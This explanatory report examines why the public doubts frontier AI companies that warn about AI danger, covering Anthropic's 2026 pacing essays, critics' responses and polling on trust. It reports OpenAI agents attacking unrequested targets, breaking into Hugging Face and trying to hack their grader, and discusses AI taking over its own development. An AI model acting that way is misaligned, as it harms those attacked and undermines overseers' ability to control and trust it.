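# Public scepticism towards AI companies that call for caution

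## The companies, their warnings and their critics

A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some of these companies also warn the public that their systems could do catastrophic harm, and in 2026 several of their leaders said that development should slow down. Many people suspect another motive. Some think the warnings are a form of advertising, and others think large firms are trying to shut out smaller ones.

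People can doubt the claim that AI is dangerous, or they can doubt the company making it. Someone may think that AI really could escape human control and still distrust a chief executive who says so while selling it, while another person may find the chief executive sincere but mistaken. Much of the dispute over the companies' warnings depends on which of these a critic doubts, and critics do not always make that clear.

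### Companies that began with a warning

A safety-oriented company is a developer of frontier AI that says reducing AI's dangers is a main reason it exists. The clearest case is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains the company's reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that AI's dangers depend on how developers build it, and that a sizable number of actors can build it. A careful company could therefore lower the risk for everyone by publishing its safety methods and pushing rivals to match its good practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

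He also concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. That tension would exist even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere, which is one reason arguments about sincerity settle less than people expect.

The founders of OpenAI and xAI also warned of danger when they launched the companies. In December 2015, OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced it as a non-profit and wrote that human-level AI could do enormous damage if people built or used it badly. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. A few months later he launched xAI, now part of SpaceX. He hoped it would be a safer route to a technology he did not expect anyone to stop.

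Amodei's worry about AI predates Anthropic. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, traces it to a 2013 debate about superintelligence, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry. By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI and feared an arms race between developers. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, whose presentation to OpenAI's executives suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body. This history is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell a product, but weaker evidence about how his statements affect Anthropic now, when far more money is at stake.

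Anthropic is the main example because it has warned the most and has had the most at stake in its warnings. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) called it the "loudest of the frontier AI labs on safety concerns". According to Stan's *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (2026), in the first half of 2026 the company published a 19,000-word essay on AI's risks, weakened its own safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model, called for an industry slowdown, released the model after all and filed to sell shares to the public. Then, on 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to pull its most powerful models. Washington had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, according to Fortune (2026). The models were back by early July, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

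| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full version of its text generator GPT-2 and begins a staged release |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable |
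| 26 January 2026 | Amodei publishes the essay "The Adolescence of Technology" |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic revises the RSP |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic publishes "When AI Builds Itself" |
| 12 June 2026 | US export controls force Anthropic to pull its most powerful models |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test |
| July 2026 | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies sign "Pacing the Frontier" |
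| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei publishes Part 2, with principles for legislation |

### June 2026: the option to pause

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better AI systems with less and less human involvement. In its fullest form, a system could develop its own successor with no human help. Favaro and Clark say that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". OpenAI had already described the same process as potentially dangerous in a December 2025 blog post, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

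Much of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. On a standard exercise in speeding up a small AI training program, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Favaro and Clark still see a gap mainly in judgement, such as choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust.

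They then describe three possible futures. Progress might stall, which they think unlikely. AI might do most of the development work while people still set the direction, which they think the evidence suggests. Or AI might take over the whole process, including setting the direction, and the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could then compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

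Favaro and Clark want the world to be able to slow frontier development, or stop it for a while, so that safety research and social institutions can catch up. This is a narrower request than a call for a pause. An effective pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Favaro and Clark think this would be harder than arms control, because a developer can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and whoever cheats might take the lead. One lab could pause alone now, but they think that would mostly change which company was ahead.

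Anthropic "expects" that it would slow or pause if the means of verification existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In the meantime, it promised research on verification and a series of conversations with policymakers and others.

Some coverage turned Anthropic's request for the means to pause into a stronger demand. Fortune (2026) reported that the company, valued at almost $1 trillion and about to go public, was "urging an industrywide pause". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* was closer to the text, describing a call for companies to be ready to slow down. The difference matters for judging the critics, because a firm that keeps building looks inconsistent when it demands a pause, but less obviously so, if at all, when it asks only for the means to pause.

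That same month, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves slowly, comparing political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. In July, the idea of building the means to slow AI development spread beyond Anthropic, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

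### September 2026: slower, without stopping

By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He said two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents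 had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are the precedent. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver for the purpose.
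3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, he explained, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones; using them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now favours a slowdown because current models are worth studying, and he believes that even an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He expects developers to gain this time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead, provided that they coordinate. A sceptic will notice that, by this account, caution would require little sacrifice from developers.

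The heads of three competing developers endorsed the essay within about a day. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk, who counts Anthropic as a major customer for his data centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought the details needed refining (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). In July he had proposed a US-led standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Altman went a little further on 15 September, saying that OpenAI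 would not wait for Congress, though he too insisted that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

Of these endorsements, only Altman's included a specific commitment, and it covered only the first step. Agreement among competitors is also ambiguous evidence, because the people closest to the technology may be responding to a shared danger or a shared advantage.

Anthropic's position on pausing became harder to follow in the autumn. In the second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Favaro and Clark had written in June that the company would probably join a verified pause. The two statements are partly compatible, since the June text concerned a temporary pause under a system of checks that does not yet exist. But one of Amodei's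 reasons, that AI has great benefits, would also apply to a verified pause. In November he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more broadly. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

### Three audiences

The general public mostly learns about these texts second-hand. Berkowitz judged that the safety debate reached the public in the second week of September, and he credited the resignation of an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, more than anything a company had published. He described a "sudden surge of public and congressional outrage", which implies that the people who were outraged believed the danger was real. This is one reporter's impression of one week, though, and only surveys can show whether most people share that outrage.

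Commentators and industry rivals have more specific complaints, and they disagree with one another. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya attacked Amodei's motives, writing in a post that Berkowitz quotes that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, was more sympathetic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and granted that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company offering advice was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares.

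The Internet Governance Project, a group of policy scholars, rejected the message. They disputed that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system, and they argued that a global pause would be unworkable whoever proposed it. Every government and computer firm would have to comply, each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and nobody could force a powerful state to stop cheating. An effective pause would also require worldwide surveillance of computing. They granted that Anthropic had recognised part of this problem, but thought its proposal for more research on verification did not address the hard part, which is getting rival states to commit.

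People who work on AI safety tend to accept the danger and complain that the companies' proposals are too weak. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction. But he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China would allow without an international deal. They want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but does not really argue for it. No proposal from Anthropic could satisfy both Lifland and the Internet Governance Project, which thinks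 a pause cannot work.

These audiences share many of the same reasons for disbelief, though they combine them differently. Alexander lists three and rejects them all. The first is that warnings are advertising, because a system capable of killing everyone would also seem capable of doing office work. Another is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular, he says, is that the companies seek regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to serve their own interests. Other critics accuse the companies of hypocrisy, arguing that people who believed the warnings would not build the technology. Some call the statements performative, meaning made for show and without commitment, and point to pledges that companies later weakened. Another reason is that earlier alarms, starting with GPT-2, were not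 followed by the predicted harm. Some listeners may also distrust rich and famous executives on any subject.

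## What polls show about belief in the warnings and trust in AI companies

After the heads of several AI companies backed slower development in September 2026, American pollsters soon asked the public about it. Most respondents thought AI might threaten humanity, and most distrusted the leaders of AI companies, but only about a quarter thought the leaders' warnings were marketing. Outright disbelief therefore looks less common among the public than published commentary suggests, though only one of these polls included a direct question about it.

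### Worried about AI and distrustful of the people building it

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The same poll found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% trusted them "not so much", 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

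The same people answered both questions, so at least 47% of the sample must have been worried about human survival and had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (73% plus 74%, minus 100%). That is at least 64% of those who were worried. Their distrust did not stop them from worrying about the danger the companies warn of. They may have believed the companies' warnings despite distrusting the source, or their fear may have come from somewhere else.

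Their fear also differs somewhat from the one the companies describe. Amodei's September essay and Anthropic's June paper both focus on AI systems that act on their own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% may therefore be thinking of terrorists or governments, and may never have thought much about a swarm of agents or AI that builds its own successor.

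People who believe AI is dangerous and distrust the companies building it have an obvious reason to want someone else in charge. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were against. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported on a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In Anthropic's Public Record survey of 51,993 people, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed.

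The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, had posed a starker choice to 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, a week after Anthropic asked for the means to pause. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 24% preferred standards that companies would write and check themselves, while 62% preferred standards that the federal government would set and evaluate. The question mentioned that AI companies might understand the technology best, so respondents had heard the case for self-regulation.

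A warning is therefore a poor way for a company to win public permission to regulate itself, because the more seriously people take the danger, the less reason they have to leave it to a firm they distrust. Amodei's plan for outside evaluators and legislation would give these majorities some of what they want. The agreement President Trump announced with technology executives on 29 September would give them less, since it relies on voluntary measures instead of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal.

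But the public has little faith in the government either. In a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said they could trust neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a CBS News poll in May, 67% of adults said government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately. The 74% distrust figure for AI executives is less damning when hardly anyone else with power over AI scores well. None of these surveys rated executives, politicians and scientists on the same scale, so they cannot show how much of the distrust is specific to AI companies.

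### Whether people think the leaders mean it

*Politico* commissioned a poll that asked whether AI leaders believe their own warnings. This is a narrower question than whether people trust them, since trust covers competence and a willingness to put other people first as well as honesty. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei published his first essay on pacing. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said that such warnings are marketing, intended to make AI products appear more powerful or important, and roughly a quarter gave neither answer.

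Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded that those who doubt the industry's sincerity "appear to be a loud minority". The reaction to Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, fits that description. A few days earlier, he had backed a colleague's resignation post and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that much of the response treated this as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. If so, the marketing theory was much more popular among people discussing Hubinger's post than among the public. The comparison is rough, though, because it sets a reporter's impression of the commentary, which nobody has polled, against a national sample.

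Half the public finds the leaders sincere in one poll, and three-quarters distrust them in another. These findings are compatible. A person can believe that a chief executive is frightened of his own product but doubt that he will act on that fear when it costs him money. A person can also distrust his judgment while accepting that he is sincere.

People also attribute several motives to the companies at once. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults with YouGov from 13 to 15 May, asking, "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" and taking a yes or no on each of four endings:

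- "Give themselves more power": 78% yes
- "Replace human workers with AI": 78% yes
- "Make scientific and medical advancements": 71% yes
- "Make tasks easier for people to do": 68% yes

By the same arithmetic, at least 49% thought the companies were after both power and scientific progress. Such mixed views complicate the *Politico* result, because someone who thinks Amodei is genuinely alarmed, but also that the alarm is good for business, does not fit neatly under either sincerity or marketing. Nor does someone who suspects him of wanting rules that would hurt smaller rivals. The 26% therefore probably underestimates how many people suspect some ulterior motive, and the half who think the leaders are sincere do not necessarily trust them.

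Focus groups provide the closest thing to a test of the messengers themselves. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of dial tests, in which participants register their reactions moment by moment as they listen to a script. The rounds took place in late July and in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

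For the second round, Engagious removed the three executives from its script and told the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them. This suggests that an incident persuades some people who would not take an executive's word. But the groups were small, and Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random. It had also rewritten other parts of the script and added a passage acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the different reaction.

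The polls have two larger gaps. The first is that they don't show which company people had in mind. Quinnipiac asked about "the leaders of AI companies", and YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November, was about the leaders of "major AI companies" as a group. Respondents might have been thinking of Musk, Altman or Mark Zuckerberg. These questions can't show whether people trust Anthropic much more than the average AI company or no more at all.

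There is also no earlier result for the *Politico* question about sincerity, so it cannot show whether caution messages have lost credibility. More people may have believed the leaders in 2023, or fewer may have, since the companies could then cite less in support of their warnings. On the three days of the September poll, about twice as many respondents believed the leaders were sincere as saw the warnings as marketing.

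### How much danger, and how urgent

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction vary enormously, mostly because the poll questions differ. The lowest figure comes from a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Jain (2026) presented that poll in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, shortly before the summer's events. A Yahoo/YouGov poll reported by Android Central dates from late October 2025, before all of the 2026 warnings.

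| Source | Fieldwork | Sample | What pollsters asked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Android Central | Late October 2025 | Americans | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Anadolu Agency | 13 to 15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
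| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24 to 27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

These rows can't be read as a trend because Quinnipiac asked about concern and The Argument asked about likelihood. A person can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility without thinking it likely, so Quinnipiac's question will always get more people to say yes. The 2025 poll does show that a majority already called AI's destruction of humanity at least somewhat likely months before Anthropic asked for the means to pause and Amodei called for a slowdown. Landymore wrote that the public is, by and large, "buying what AI leaders are saying", but some people may have believed it long before those calls.

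Party differences also depend on the question. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The gap is wider on the stronger claim that AI's risks are "very serious". In an *Economist*/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans accepted that claim, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

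When polls offer both options, people tend to prefer slowing AI development to stopping it. In Quinnipiac's poll, which gave four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. In the *Politico* poll, which offered a choice between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue.

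AIPI's polling shows how much an answer can depend on the alternatives offered. It asked the same voters twice about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. The safest reading of all these polls is that most people want more restraint than they see now and that fewer want a halt. This puts the public fairly close to Amodei's position on pace, though the polls give little evidence of whether he persuaded anyone. In Lange's sample, where 69% said they had followed the news of the companies' calls, 55% similarly thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing.

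People can also agree with a warning without caring much about it. In The Argument's poll, just 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. Only about two in every 27 people who expected AI to end humanity put it among their top concerns. Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical for people who do not see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could move quickly once they do. The question allowed only two issues, so AI had to compete with everyday concerns such as rent and medical bills. The fieldwork ended a day before Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself" and months before the September alarm. AI then became a prominent subject in the midterm campaign, so the 6% may be well out of date.

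### Did the warnings cause the hostility?

Some people in the industry complain instead that the public believes the warnings too readily. Andrew Ng, who runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It* that hype about danger "has done real damage to trust in our field". He puts much of the blame on leading AI companies that compare their technology to nuclear weapons to make it seem extraordinarily powerful, and he regrets that a significant part of the public has taken them seriously. He also suspects some companies of using fear to lobby for laws against competing products such as open-source models.

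Ng's charge is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody believes the companies, because the warnings could hardly have frightened people who dismissed them as advertising. A critic might reply that the warnings frightened some people while others dismissed them, or that someone can be frightened by a warning and still resent the company that issued it. The overlap in the Quinnipiac poll is compatible with that. But then the companies' problem would be that people believe the warnings too much, which calls for a different remedy than if they believed them too little.

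Amodei answered this kind of criticism in a post on X in August 2026. He agreed that the public views AI negatively but did not think that he or other leaders had caused this by warning about risks. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". In his view, the causes go back decades and AI is only the latest case. He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, and that most people now find a promise to cure cancer deceptive but would be won over by an actual cure. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also defended honesty about risk on practical grounds, arguing that it is no worse for public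 trust than ignoring or distracting from dangers that people "instinctively understand are real".

Both men have something at stake. Amodei was defending his own conduct, and Ng sells training in AI and wants people to adopt it. Neither offered evidence that favours his explanation over the other's. Ng cited a survey by the publicity firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, while in China 10% rejected it and 54% embraced it. The survey shows that Americans are unusually hostile to AI, but general distrust of institutions could explain that just as well as executives frightening the public.

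Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points since April 2025. In late September, after Anthropic's June paper, the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's call for a slowdown, the figure was 53%. The large rise therefore came before the most intense months of warning, which added nothing measurable. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but sampling error alone could produce a three-point change.

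The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has better evidence on the summer because it surveyed largely the same people twice. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey of 1,330 adults from February and March with one of 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July; 1,241 people took part in both. When asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years, 42% expected a negative one in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference too small to count as a change. Although pessimism about AI as a whole did not grow, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same months. Quinnipiac also found growing opposition to data centres, from 65% in March to 72% in September. Claims Journal connects the backlash with rising electricity prices, which are a more obvious reason to oppose a local data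 centre than extinction warnings are.

Worry about jobs is another possible explanation for distrust of AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys conducted with Bentley University, found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. The rise was sharpest among adults under 30, from 62% to 75%. In that group, the share who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 36% to 47%, and the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. People this age are just starting to look for work, so the job market may explain the shift. Concern about education may matter too. *Quinnipiac University Poll* (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026.

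Executives may also have contributed to fears about jobs, however, because some of the most quoted predictions of job losses came from them. Ma recalls Amodei's forecast that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, and says that Amodei and Altman have since softened their message as their companies prepare to sell shares. In March, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) criticised bleak forecasts from Altman and from the head of the software company Palantir, at a time when only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. The polls cited here do not show whether a young graduate who fears for her career got that fear from job listings or from an interview with an AI executive. Ng's argument is stronger if "hype about danger" includes unemployment than if it means extinction alone.

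In Gallup's longer series, the share of all adults who thought AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Neither Ng's nor Amodei's explanation fully accounts for this pattern. Ng could point out that warnings were loud in 2023, the year of the open letter calling for a pause, but attitudes then improved even though the warnings continued. Amodei's explanation, that distrust goes back decades, can account for a low level of trust, but something newer must explain why opinion turned so quickly after 2025. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who say AI makes them angry also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

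Amodei's claim that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive looks wrong. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries and 16% a negative one, by far the best result among the 13 areas it covered. The May CBS poll found that 71% believed the companies really are trying to bring about scientific and medical advances. Amodei's broader point, that results would do more for trust than advertising, could still be right.

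On balance, the polls suggest that neither the June nor the September warnings were a main cause of the hostility, since most of the measured increase came before them. The polls are less useful for ruling out the effect of several years of statements by many executives, including predictions about jobs. To rule that out, researchers would have to show some people the warnings and others nothing, then compare how the two groups feel about AI and about the company.

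### What airlines learned about the word "safe"

A marketing version of Ng's complaint is that talk of safety does harm even when it is honest. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, compares Anthropic with airlines, which long ago stopped advertising their safety. According to research she cites by the historian Richard Popp, by the 1930s airlines kept mountains, night flying, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements because each might make a customer think of a crash. Pan Am promoted its security anyway in the 1980s, during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert told Gioino that the bombing finally persuaded the industry to drop the word "safe".

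Gioino explains the effect by association. A company that keeps calling itself the safe choice reminds customers that the product might be dangerous, just as telling people not to think of an elephant, in the linguist George Lakoff's example, makes them picture one. She thinks Anthropic's approach worked on engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, who took its talk of catastrophe as a sign of diligence, but put off everybody else. Her example is a television advertisement that showed a burning house and then rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Altman said he had thought it was satire.

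The comparison usefully shows that one message reaches audiences with different needs, but it gives only weak support for advice to Anthropic. When airlines dropped safety from their advertising, the law still required a safety briefing on every flight, so passengers kept hearing about the danger from a more suitable source. If an AI company stopped giving warnings, the public would have no equivalent briefing. Pan Am was also reassuring passengers about its own service, whereas Amodei mostly warns about the whole industry, including his own company, and asks for rules. Gioino reports no measurement of the advertisement's effect on viewers. Even if silence were better for sales, it would not necessarily be better for a public that has to decide what to do about a real risk.

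### Fear, and what listeners can do with it

Psychologists have spent decades studying fear appeals, which are messages that frighten people in order to persuade them, mostly in health campaigns. In Kim Witte's influential extended parallel process model, from 1992, people first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them. If it is, they judge whether some response would work and whether they could carry it out. They tend to deal with the danger if they see an effective response, but if they are frightened and see none, they tend to deal with the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the message as manipulation. Experiments have generally found that fear appeals persuade people, and that they work better with clear advice on what to do. A smoker can stop smoking, but it is less clear what someone can do when told that AI might escape human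 control.

Amodei's three steps for slowing AI are all for companies and governments to take. Ordinary listeners can vote or write to a representative, but many distrust both parties on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who mentioned the *Terminator* films and feared losing his job to self-driving trucks: "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Under Witte's model, people who feel both afraid and powerless would often stop thinking about the danger. This may be why the voters who expect extinction leave AI off their list of important issues, though Jain's explanation, that the threat still feels abstract, fits them equally well.

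The Engagious groups offer a partial check. Participants in both rounds heard about government measures against the danger, such as mandatory incident reports and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, and supported them. So the conservatives who dismissed the executives' warnings in July had already heard about a remedy. A real incident apparently changed their minds in August, which suggests that they had lacked proof more than a solution. Some of the liberals did lack a solution they trusted, because they liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently. One woman asked who would be regulating the regulators.

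Ordinary people can influence data centres more easily than any other part of the AI industry. Residents can do nothing about recursive self-improvement, but they can oppose a data centre at a planning meeting and sometimes win. Ng mentions local protests in Indiana that defeated a Google project. This may partly explain why opposition to local data centres grew so much in 2026 while expectations about AI's overall effect on the country barely changed, though higher electricity bills are a simpler explanation.

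## Warnings taken as advertising

About a quarter of Americans in the *Politico* poll accepted the marketing theory, which critics call "doom marketing". Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains the term as hyping products "as so good that they're bad".

When a company says that its product is dangerous, a sceptical listener infers that the product must be powerful, because a feeble one could not do much damage. Customers and investors pay for power, so the company has a reason to give the warning whether or not it is true. The listener therefore gives the warning less weight, or none.

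The weakest step in the advertising theory is the inference that a dangerous product must be powerful. Bad brakes make a car dangerous, but manufacturers don't advertise them. The inference works when the dangerous ability is also the useful one, as with an AI model that finds holes in software and can help someone rob a bank or protect it. It works badly when the danger is that the product ignores instructions. The OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had chosen were certainly capable, but the attacks would not attract a firm that was thinking of handing its accounts to such agents.

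### Suspected motives in the laboratory

Social psychologist Harold Kelley described the discounting principle in the early 1970s. People give one cause of an action less weight when they can see another plausible cause. A chief executive might warn about AI because it is dangerous or because warnings help sell it, and people who find both explanations plausible will give each less weight.

Edward Jones, Keith Davis and Kenneth Gergen demonstrated the effect in 1961. Participants listened to a recorded interview with a man who wanted to be a submariner or an astronaut, and they knew which personality the job required. They felt they had learned little about him when he described himself as the right type, since any applicant would say that, but were much more confident that he meant it when he described himself as the wrong type.

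Speakers gain credibility when they argue against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams reported in 1966 that a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone that the courts should have less power, but was very persuasive when he argued that they should have more. A company that calls its own product dangerous should benefit from this effect, because the statement looks bad for business. But listeners who accept the advertising theory don't give the company that credit, because they think the warning helps sell the product. Much of the argument about sincerity therefore depends on whether alarm really does bring in money.

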